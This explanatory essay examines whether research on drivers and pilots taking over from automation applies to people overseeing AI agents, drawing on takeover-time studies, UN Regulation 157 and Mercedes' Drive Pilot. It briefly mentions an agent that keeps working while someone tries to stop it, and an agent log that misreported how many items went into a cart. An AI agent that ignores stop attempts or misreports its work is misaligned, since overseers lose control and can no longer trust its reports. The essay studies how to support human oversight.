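# Whether driving and aviation takeover findings transfer to AI agents that escalate to humans

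## What taking over from a machine involves, in a car and with an AI agent

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, a takeover is the moment when a person takes control of a task, or of a decision within it, from a machine. A handback is the same event, described as the machine returning control to the person. Psychologists and engineers have studied takeovers since the 1970s, at first with pilots and industrial plant operators and later with drivers of automated cars. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, describe early experiments in which pilots who had been using automation were slower to notice changes in how the aircraft handled, and recovered less well, than pilots who had stayed in manual control.

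Takeovers now also happen in desk work, with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. At some points, a person has to make a decision or continue the task without the agent. It is an open question whether the findings about drivers and pilots hold for people who use agents, and the answer probably differs from finding to finding.

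Two invented but ordinary cases show what taking over involves. In the first, a driver on a motorway is watching a video while the car steers, brakes and keeps its distance. The car approaches roadworks that the system cannot handle. It sounds a tone, displays a dashboard message to take the wheel, and begins to slow. The driver has a few seconds to look up, work out which lane is closing, and steer.

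A developer asks a coding agent to move a program's login code to a new library, then turns to her email. When she looks again, the agent has worked for forty minutes, changed nineteen files, and stopped with a question about whether accounts from the old scheme should keep working. A short delay will do no harm, but she didn't see the agent make the changes, and the right answer depends on some of them.

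### When a driver must respond

The usual classification of automated cars, SAE International's engineering standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Takeover requests, which tell the driver to resume driving, belong to Level 3. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise all the time. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, describes this as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on, and the driver may stop watching the road but must be available to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its service area.

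A Level 3 system works only inside its operational design domain, the stated conditions of road, speed and weather its makers built it for. A person stays on call because a car may drive well inside that domain and still be unable to cope with leaving it, a limitation SAE International (2016) noted in an earlier edition of the standard.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, and their timeline defines the field's terms. When the car meets a situation outside its domain, it issues a takeover request and starts a precaution such as slowing down. The time budget is the time from the request until the system disengages or the car reaches the hazard. The driver stops watching the video, takes in the road and acts. Takeover time is the interval from the request to the first deliberate input, which researchers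 usually identify by a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. Some studies measure only until the hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject that measure because returning the hands is largely reflex and takes about as long in every scenario, whereas deliberate steering requires some understanding of the situation. If nobody responds, the car may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop.

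The levels describe the role the design expects a person to play, whatever the person actually does. In SAE International's example, someone who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Agent users are in a similar position. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that vendors and regulators tell users to audit, review and double-check what agents do, while almost nothing in the products helps them do so.

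### What the person lacks at that moment

Situation awareness is the standard name for what a driver has to recover. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and anticipating what it will do next. Later writers treat these as three levels. The driver in the roadworks sees cones (perception), realises that the left lane is ending (comprehension) and expects the lorry alongside to hold its position (projection). The developer has to see which files changed, understand that the new code ignores old accounts, and foresee that some customers will be unable to log in after the release. A driver or developer can perceive the relevant details without understanding them or anticipating what will follow.

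A person is out of the loop if they have not been following the task and so lack situation awareness when asked to take over. Merat and colleagues, a working group of academics, carmakers and government researchers, proposed a finer scheme for driving. A driver who controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. They treat these as regions of a continuum. A Level 3 driver is therefore out of the loop by design, and so is a developer who reads her email while an AI agent works.

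Endsley and Kiris tested the consequences in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, made decisions for the operator. When the expert system failed, operators took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. How much awareness operators lost depended heavily on how much control they kept. Because the task involved making decisions rather than steering, it is closer to work with AI agents than an emergency stop is.

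An operator can in principle regain awareness in minutes, but not lost skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control with examples from the flight deck, argues that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including rescuing the process when the automation fails. This takes physical skill, which deteriorates without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust a control and when. An experienced operator who has only been watching may therefore handle the plant like a beginner, set it oscillating, and then be unable to tell whether the readings show a fault or the effect of their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. Operators whose skills have declined also need more skill than usual, because they are called on when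 something has already gone wrong.

This loss through lack of practice is called skill decay. Bainbridge also worried that later operators would never acquire the skill at all. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, but she doubted that later generations would have such experience. This led to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may need the most spending on training. Her paper is an argument based on examples and other people's studies, and she ran no experiment for it.

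Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents almost unchanged. They argue that the more a person relies on an agent, the less able that person becomes to oversee it. They may be right, but theirs is a position paper. It draws on research on older automation and chatbots, and on developers' accounts of their own experience, and it ends by calling for empirical work to settle the question.

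### How an agent's task reaches a person

Agent software hands work to people in more ways than a car does. One well-documented example is Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that operates a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its users can edit the agent's plan before it starts, must approve any irreversible action, can take over the live browser at any time, and receive a final answer with a summary of the process. Other agents also ask questions mid-task, or stop when they cannot get further. This makes five kinds of event, not counting plan review, which works much like a question asked before the start.

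| How the task arrives | What the person receives | What the agent is doing | Nearest case in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One decision | Usually waiting | Partial takeover: a decision without the controls |
| Permission prompt | A yes or no on one action | Waiting | Supervision, one act at a time |
| Stop on failure | The whole task, part done | Nothing | Level 3 takeover |
| Finished report | A result and the agent's account of it | Nothing | None; this is review |
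| Interruption by the person | The task in whatever state it has reached | Still working until it halts | Level 2 driver who grabs the wheel |

Questions, permission prompts and stops on failure are escalations, meaning handbacks that the agent starts. The stop on failure comes closest to what driving researchers study, because the person has to continue unfinished work. After a question, control returns to the agent. The person needs to understand only the part of the task that affects one decision, though they may have to do some reading to find out how much that is.

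A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent performs it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that answering one is a bigger task than it looks, because to judge the action well, the user has to keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it did earlier, and the interface offers little help with any of that. If so, answering a prompt demands as much of users as supervising the agent does, even though they may not have been supervising it.

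When an agent delivers a finished report, the person has no control left to take. They read the agent's closing description of its own work, its self-report, and accept or reject the result. The danger is that they accept a wrong one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to use Magentic-UI on several tasks at once. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers chose tasks that the agent sometimes got wrong, so this figure doesn't estimate everyday error rates. But it shows that people working with an agent can reach wrong answers even when they have the means of checking on screen.

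An interruption reverses the order of events, because the person has to notice the trouble before the handover. A Level 2 driver has this job, and *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's table of the roles, lists disengaging immediately when the driver wants it to as one of a Level 2 system's duties. Noticing is the hard part. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening, which is less than the forty minutes the developer's agent ran.

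### Where the car and the agent part ways

The clearest difference is how long the human has to respond. A car keeps moving while the driver is still looking up, which leaves less time to act. Bainbridge sorted industrial processes by how much delay a failure permits. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. When a coding agent stops to ask a question, waiting only loses time. Waiting may do more harm if an agent stops halfway through changing a live database, or after sending the first of two messages.

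Merat and colleagues divide driving into nested loops by timescale: steering and braking within seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and choosing a route over minutes to hours. A takeover request usually requires the driver to act in the fastest loop. The developer's question about old accounts is about the direction of the work, so it is much more like choosing a route than swerving.

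A driver who looks up sees the road itself. An agent's user mostly sees a trace, the record of the agent's steps with its tool calls, commentary and screenshots, and a trace can be wrong. In the Magentic-UI study, one participant ordering a pizza with two side dishes believed a log that said three items had gone into the cart, when only two had. Pilots also depend on instruments for much of what they know, so in this respect agents differ more from cars than from cockpits.

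The developer also needs to know more about what happened before the takeover than the driver does. The driver in the roadworks can see nearly everything relevant through the windscreen, so how the car dealt with the previous thirty kilometres hardly matters. The developer's nineteen files are all the result of earlier work, and an assumption the agent made in its third minute may determine whether her answer in the fortieth is right. A participant in the same study said of a run they had not checked immediately that "it's hard for me to go back".

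Finally, a driver has one car, whereas Magentic-UI lets a user run several tasks side by side. Eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review. Someone who works this way has to form a new understanding of the situation at each return, perhaps with the previous one still in mind.

### A test for carrying a finding across

Even applying aviation findings to cars was less certain than it seemed. In 2018, Merat and colleagues wrote that people commonly expected automation to impair drivers' ability to intervene but lacked concrete evidence for it, and they wanted the effects known from aviation checked in real traffic. Applying the findings to AI agents is a bigger step. We can test whether each finding transfers by asking what condition produced it, whether agent work has that condition, and whether anyone has measured the effect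 with agents.

If a finding about drivers depends on a condition that is missing from agent work, there is no reason to expect it to carry over, however well established it is. When the condition is present, the finding is still only a prediction about agents until someone measures the effect. If a study of agents finds the effect where the condition seemed to be absent, the effect probably depends on something else.

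Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They came early because an operator keeps predictions and decisions about the plant in his head, rather than raw readings, and these take time to build. The plant also keeps running, so he must have them ready when he takes over.

A person taking over from an AI agent needs to understand the current situation, but usually no process keeps running while she catches up. A developer can therefore spend a quarter of an hour catching up after the agent's question arrives instead of before. Having been away should then make her answers slower, or worse if she answers at once.

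There is little evidence on the third question. Several of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants called the trace verbose and repetitive, and one described drifting off while an AI tool works and then wondering "what actually happened?" These remarks come from one-hour sessions with people new to the tool. The study did not compare participants who had followed a run with participants who came back to it, so it did not measure how much being away affected them. The need to rebuild a picture of the situation plausibly carries over from driving to AI agents, and the urgency usually does not, but the size of the effect is untested. An experiment could measure it by having one group watch the agent work and another arrive only when it stops, asking both the same question, and recording how long they take and how often they are right.

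## How long drivers need to take over, and whether agents impose a deadline

Researchers study takeovers mostly in driving simulators, where they can put a distracted driver in front of a hazard without hurting anyone. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that follows the usual sequence. Participants sat in front of three large screens, with a steering wheel and pedals, and first practised switching the automation on and off. In the test, they drove by hand for a minute on a dual carriageway, then switched on the automation. A minute later, text began to scroll across a small screen to their right, and they read it for about six minutes while their car followed another at 110 km/h.

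Two seconds after the text stopped, the car in front moved into the left lane, revealing a stationary vehicle, and the system issued its takeover request as an audio prompt and a message on the side screen. At its current speed, the driver's car would reach the stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and within three seconds the first was in the driver's blind spot. The driver could move into the left lane between them, slow down and move in behind both, or brake to a stop.

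Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 hit another vehicle, usually the first of the fast cars. Among the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and waited for both cars to pass, and 22 merged between them. Schnebelen and colleagues chose this scenario because 59% of drivers had crashed in an earlier version of it, so the collision rate in this study does not estimate the danger on real roads. They excluded five other people, some because of technical faults and others because their takeovers failed in different ways, such as losing control of the car or not responding.

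After the drive, participants marked on a diagram which other vehicles they had seen at the moment of the takeover request, and whether each was faster or slower than their own. Those who had avoided a collision scored somewhat higher than those who had crashed. This is consistent with situation awareness helping drivers avoid collisions, but crashing a minute earlier may also have affected what people remembered.

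Schnebelen and colleagues counted collisions, though researchers more often measure takeover time. Takeover time is easier to compare between studies, but a short one doesn't mean the takeover was safe, since a driver can respond in two seconds by steering into the path of an overtaking car.

### The average driver and the slow ones

The best-known figure for takeover time is a mean of 2.72 seconds, from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 129 studies covering 4,556 people. The figure is the mean of 520 averages, each for one group of participants under one set of conditions. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues repeats it as the average of 520 takeover cases, which could be misread as individual takeovers. The group averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and are right-skewed, with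 most values at the short end and a long tail of slow ones.

Urgency explains a good part of this spread. Groups facing an imminent collision took 2.25 seconds on average, while groups with no foreseeable collision, or at least fifteen seconds before one, took 3.95 seconds. At the extremes, people who had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds, and people who saw a sixty-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. In experiments that varied only the time budget, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with a long budget than with a short one. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how fast drivers believe they have to be, so Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate the ability to take over from the motivation to do it.

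Takeover times vary much more between drivers when the situation isn't urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers resumed control in routine situations after reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, as quoted in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026).

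Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. In the meta-analysis, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, whereas looking at something hands-free added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were also one second faster on the second takeover in an experiment than on the first, so these averages may underestimate how long real drivers need, since they may go months between requests. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a recent simulator study, varied both the hazard and the distraction and found that the hazard had the larger effect. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for a pedestrian than for a crashed car in the road, whether or not they had been holding a conversation or doing a memory task.

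Simulator times may not match those in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from a report of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, less than half the figure from the literature. The drivers and situations may also have differed, so the gap does not necessarily mean that simulators slow people down. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between crude and elaborate simulators, but only five of their 129 studies used a real car. Models that predict takeover time also rely mostly on simulator data, which limits how well they generalise to the road (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*).

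A time budget has to work for slow drivers as well, and the mean reveals little about them. As an illustration, suppose that individual takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The numbers are invented. The shape is a reasonable guess, since a lognormal curve fitted Zhang and colleagues' group averages better than a normal one did. The time within which a given share of drivers has responded is then

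t = 2.5 × e^(0.5z)

where z is the matching point on the standard bell curve. For 95% of drivers z is 1.645 and t is about 5.7 seconds. For 99% z is 2.326 and t is about 8 seconds. The mean of this distribution is 2.8 seconds, and if the car disengaged at that moment, about 40% of drivers would not yet have touched the controls to any purpose. A seven-second budget would still be too short for one driver in fifty. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of lecture slides, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so the mean is the wrong place to look for them.

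Drivers also need time to finish the manoeuvre after their first input. Liang and colleagues call this margin the takeover buffer, and propose that

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets implied an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself. One study tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions within its target rate. With a seven-second budget, a driver must respond within three seconds to have four left. Under the invented distribution above, about 36% of drivers would be slower than that.

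Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about that long to regain situation awareness. Other studies in Liang and colleagues' review found that awareness was still low after seven seconds, or that most drivers would need longer in real takeovers. Recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds, and the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping uses ten. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds over 15. The appropriate time also depends on speed, as one study concluded that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h and about right between 100 and 130 km/h.

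A time budget can be too long because of how people react to early requests. Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then declining gently after a peak. They sketched this curve from patterns in the literature and ask for experiments to test it. Drivers with very little time overreact or crash. When drivers have too much time, safety roughly levels off, but the takeover becomes inefficient and irritating. The exception is a driver who ignores an early request because they think it is a false alarm.

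### How long recovery takes after the first input

Drivers take time to return to normal driving after they first turn the wheel. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined data from two simulator studies on city roads and found that steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle. Physical signs of stress lasted longer. In an earlier study by Gruden's group, the heart's response to a takeover request lasted almost a minute.

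Other measures give different results. Gruden and colleagues review three experiments in which drivers said "stable" once they felt in full control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. These figures probably describe several processes that run at different speeds rather than a single recovery time.

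Perception and understanding seem to be among the slower parts of a takeover. Gruden and colleagues cite one study in which drivers reacted fastest when given three seconds' warning, but most safely and with the least effort when given seven. In another, situation awareness was best when the request came 16 to 30 seconds ahead. A typical driver would have started steering well before that much time had passed. If these results hold, the usual takeover time measures an action that many people perform before they understand the situation.

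Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads from Level 2 systems, where drivers often step in without a request. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They calculated the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

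Even drivers who chose when to take over, and who in most cases had begun to brake or steer before the system disengaged, had less margin just after taking control than before. This does not show that they did worse than the system would have done, because they tended to step in because the gap was already closing, and braking takes a moment to have an effect.

### When the machine can wait

All these figures come from cars that keep moving towards something, whereas an agent that has stopped to ask a question can usually wait. Neither the 2.72 seconds nor the seven-second budget therefore predicts anything about the developer whose agent has changed nineteen files. (An agent that carries on working while someone tries to stop it is a different problem.)

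Sometimes the deadline comes from outside the agent. An agent repairing an online shop that has gone down may ask whether to restore last night's backup while the shop is losing orders. An agent booking train tickets may ask for approval at the payment page, where the session will expire in ten minutes. An agent may propose a trade at a price that will have moved by the time anyone reads the message. An agent handling a phone call may need a supervisor to approve a refund while the customer waits. It is unclear how often agents hand work back under such deadlines.

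In such cases the reasoning about time budgets applies again, with different numbers. If the ticket site allows ten minutes and the user needs fifteen to catch up, the agent should ask before it opens the session. Designers would also have to plan for slow users, since there is no reason to expect office workers to vary less than drivers do. If the user misses the deadline, an expired booking session usually means starting again, but a trade at the wrong price is harder to undo. The caller waiting for a refund is the case most like driving, because even half a minute of silence is awkward and the supervisor has to answer from whatever the agent passes on.

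Without a deadline, a person may not answer at all. In one office study, people never resumed 40% of their interrupted tasks. Unlike a car's takeover request, an agent's question may sit behind other messages for hours, until the person has forgotten what the task was for. Liang and colleagues' curve falls only gently when drivers have too much time, but their longest budgets are under a minute, and no driving research covers delays of several hours.

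### How long programmers take to resume

Research on interrupted office work gives a better idea of how long people take to resume a task on a computer. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, with most of the data from 2005. They counted a break of fifteen minutes or more as the end of a session, and measured what they call edit lag, the time between returning to the program and first changing the code.

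Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained any editing. In about 30% of sessions it took them more than half an hour. Parnin and Rugaber think programmers spent many of these long delays debugging, when they may work for a long time before changing anything.

Programmers tended to resume editing sooner when they didn't have to look around the code first. Parnin and Rugaber had detailed records of this for the 12 programmers in one of their two data sets. When these programmers resumed in the last piece of code they had edited, they began editing within five minutes in 57% of sessions. When they had to visit other parts of the program first, the share was 41%. They made a change without going anywhere else first in only 7.5% of sessions, and the average number of places visited was seven.

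A figure of 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after an interruption is widely quoted, for example in Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted*. It comes from essentially the same recordings, so it is not independent confirmation. Parnin and Rugaber do cite a separate study of software companies, in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover. *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (2021) measured how long developers spend on each cycle of changing a program and running it. Cycles interrupted by other activities lasted four times as long as the rest. This measurement covers the whole cycle, not just the time to resume, but it also suggests that returning to code takes minutes.

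Parnin and Rugaber did not know why each break happened. Some programmers may still have been working on the task, searching for example code or reading about the problem. Edit lag also counts useful work, such as reading and testing, that programmers would have had to do even without an interruption. It is therefore an upper limit on the time lost by being away, and the true figure may be much lower.

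The figures may still be too low for people who use AI agents, because the programmers in these studies were returning to work they had mostly done themselves and had ways of finding their place. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes. Small reminders also help. In one experiment, people resumed more slowly if the mouse pointer had moved from the last button they had clicked to the corner of the screen. The developer with nineteen changed files did not do the work, so she has no notes or last edit to return to and must rely on whatever record the agent left.

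But the agent's question may concern only three of those files. A reasonable guess for an involved question is fifteen minutes, more than three hundred times the average driver's takeover time, though the time will vary a lot.

### Hurry without a deadline

A person can hurry when nothing requires it. The developer may want the agent working again before her next meeting, have three other agents waiting, or dislike seeing a task stand still. If she answers within ten seconds, she has given herself about as much time as a driver gets, even though the problem takes minutes to understand.

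The driving studies give some reason to expect that this would make her answers worse. Drivers given short warnings reacted faster but less safely, and Schnebelen and colleagues' drivers often acted before the eight seconds were up and still hit a car they had not taken into account. But Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers with more time used more of it. The people with a sixty-second countdown did not grab the wheel at once. People who can see that there is no rush may take their time over an agent's question as well.

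The programmers in Parnin and Rugaber's recordings took their time, usually with no one forcing them to, because they had to find the right line and know what to do with it before making a useful edit. But anyone can answer an agent's question by typing "yes" without opening a file. The time programmers need to resume their own work may therefore be a better guide to how long a careful answer takes than to how long people will actually spend on one.

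Measuring this would be fairly simple, because agent software can record when a question appeared, which files the person opened and when they replied. A company could show half its users a counter of how long the agent has been idle, and see whether they answer sooner and later reverse more of their answers than the other half. Comparing quick answers with slow ones would not be enough, because people answer easy questions quickly.

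Hurried answers to an agent are also harder to learn from than hurried driving. A driver who misjudges the gap finds out within seconds, but if the developer wrongly tells her agent that the old accounts no longer matter, she may not find out until after the release, when customers complain that they cannot log in.

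## UN Regulation 157: a car that detects its own limits

A time budget helps only if the takeover request comes early enough, so the car has to detect when it is approaching a limit. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the clearest attempt to set such limits in advance. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. The original version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a revision in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

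A driver can switch the system on only under conditions listed in the regulation. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check, have no fault that affects safety, and have a working data recorder. The weather and road must be suitable, and the road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Normally, if any of these conditions lapses during the drive, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over.

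### From the request to the stop

In the regulation, a takeover request is a "transition demand", and both planned and unplanned events require one. A planned event is known in advance, such as the exit where the driver will leave the motorway. The system's makers expect unplanned events to happen sooner or later, but don't know when or where. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry.

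For a planned event, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. It shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and cuts off any film playing on its screens. The warning must become stronger within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It may begin the manoeuvre immediately only if there is a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four later supplements, which deal with other matters, such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference.

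In the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops in the safest place it can reach. The system then turns itself off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the engine.

These numbers set a minimum distance for planned events. A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

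The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver, but an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a lorry, may leave much less time. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for emergencies. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, and if a collision is imminent it must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver. In Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, the drivers had to avoid the stationary vehicle themselves.

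The car also monitors whether the driver is able to respond. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. If the driver has shown fewer than two signs of being available in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, moving the head deliberately or touching a control, the car gives a warning. It then issues a transition demand if the driver does not react within 15 seconds. So if a driver faints, 45 seconds may pass before the demand, and at least ten more before the car begins to stop.

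A driver absorbed in a film passes this test, since it detects whether someone is awake and in position. When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover demand, the system must make a stricter check before it switches off. It must confirm that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. A driver who holds the wheel and steers or brakes firmly enough can override the system without passing this check. Even the stricter check cannot show whether the driver understands the situation.

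Regulation 157 may soon cover fewer cars. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems approved under those rules.

### How Mercedes drew the boundary

In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for a Level 3 system, and it began selling the system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The German authority based its approval on the UN's technical requirements and capped the speed at 60 km/h. Mercedes counted about 13,100 kilometres of suitable German motorway, DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reported.

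Drive Pilot had a narrow operational design domain. It needed daylight, a vehicle ahead to follow, and a divided highway that Mercedes had already mapped, according to SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today*. It switched off in bad weather, and water sensors in the wheel arches measured how slippery the road was. Acceleramota reported that the American version also required clear lane markings and gentle bends. When a reporter for Good Morning America reached one of the system's limits during a test drive, red lights flashed, the beeping grew louder, the seat belt tugged at her, and she had ten seconds to take over.

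A later German version raised the limit to 95 km/h, still in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle, according to aeemobility's *Mercedes-Benz*. *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, in auto motor und sport, reported that the computer lacked the processing power for even 100 km/h.

electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported in January that the company was pausing the system. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class and EQS, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs. In autumn 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that Drive Pilot had come too early and that its narrow conditions had given customers too little benefit. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, took this to mean that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. But Auto.cz reports that the company is still working on a Level 3 version for speeds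 up to 130 km/h, with no firm date.

Meanwhile, Mercedes is promoting a Level 2 system that also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights, but which the driver must supervise. It plans to offer the system in Germany in the first half of 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany*. For now, the company has chosen this system over one that lets the driver look away but works in fewer places.

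### Why measurable limits work

Drive Pilot had commercial problems, but its boundary was sensible for a machine because engineers could list the conditions and the car could check each one. It could measure its speed, use a map to see whether the road had a central barrier, and use a sensor to detect water in a wheel arch. It did not have to judge how difficult the traffic was in general.

Measurable limits also let an authority test a car before anyone buys it. For example, the regulation defines when a lane keeping system must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in front and holds its speed. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and as it enters the lane the time to collision, in seconds, must satisfy

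time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough to remove that difference before impact. The 0.35 seconds appears to allow for a delay before the brakes act. If the other vehicle is 20 km/h slower, v is 5.56 and the threshold is about 0.8 seconds. A tester can have a vehicle cut in with one second to spare, and a car that hits it fails.

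Fixed limits help little if a car cannot detect that it has reached one. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of two production cars on a closed track in Chengdu, China. The tests were based on two crashes from 2022 in which drivers received no warning. In one, the assistance system switched off on a motorway exit ramp at 111 km/h, and the driver began to brake and steer 0.75 seconds before hitting the guardrail.

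On the track, neither car issued a takeover request. Both sounded lane-departure warnings on some bends, and the researchers counted these as requests. Car A's warnings came between 0.48 and 0.79 seconds before it left the lane, and car B's came 0.47 seconds before. Lane keeping switched off just as the warnings sounded.

Regulation 157 did not apply to these cars, because they were Level 2 and China is not among the parties that apply the regulation. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 assistance, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. The test shows how late a warning can come when a car reacts to leaving its lane instead of predicting it, but it doesn't show that an approved Level 3 car would give only half a second's warning.

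The cars could have predicted these failures from their speed and a map. The sideways acceleration a car needs to follow a bend is its speed squared divided by the bend's radius, which a map can provide well before the car arrives. Across the study's six combinations of speed and radius, car A stayed in its lane whenever it needed less than 1.9 m/s² and left it whenever it needed more than 2.2 m/s². Six combinations are too few to establish a safe limit, but a rule of this kind could have triggered a takeover request several seconds earlier.

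In the obstacle tests, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, and neither gave a warning for the overturned vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest that the perception systems may not have been trained on overturned vehicles. A rule requiring the car to request a takeover whenever something blocks the lane would not have helped, because the software did not detect that the lane was blocked.

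The study also recommends minimum warning times of 4.12 seconds for obstacles ahead and 1.87 seconds for bends, but these are weaker evidence. Both include 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers intervened. That average partly reflects the drivers' instructions, which were to step in once two seconds or less remained if the car had neither warned them nor disengaged. The figure for bends adds the 0.47 seconds of warning that car B gave, which doesn't measure how much warning a driver needs. The study used only two test drivers, both young, experienced and fully briefed.

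### Which limits can be written down for an agent

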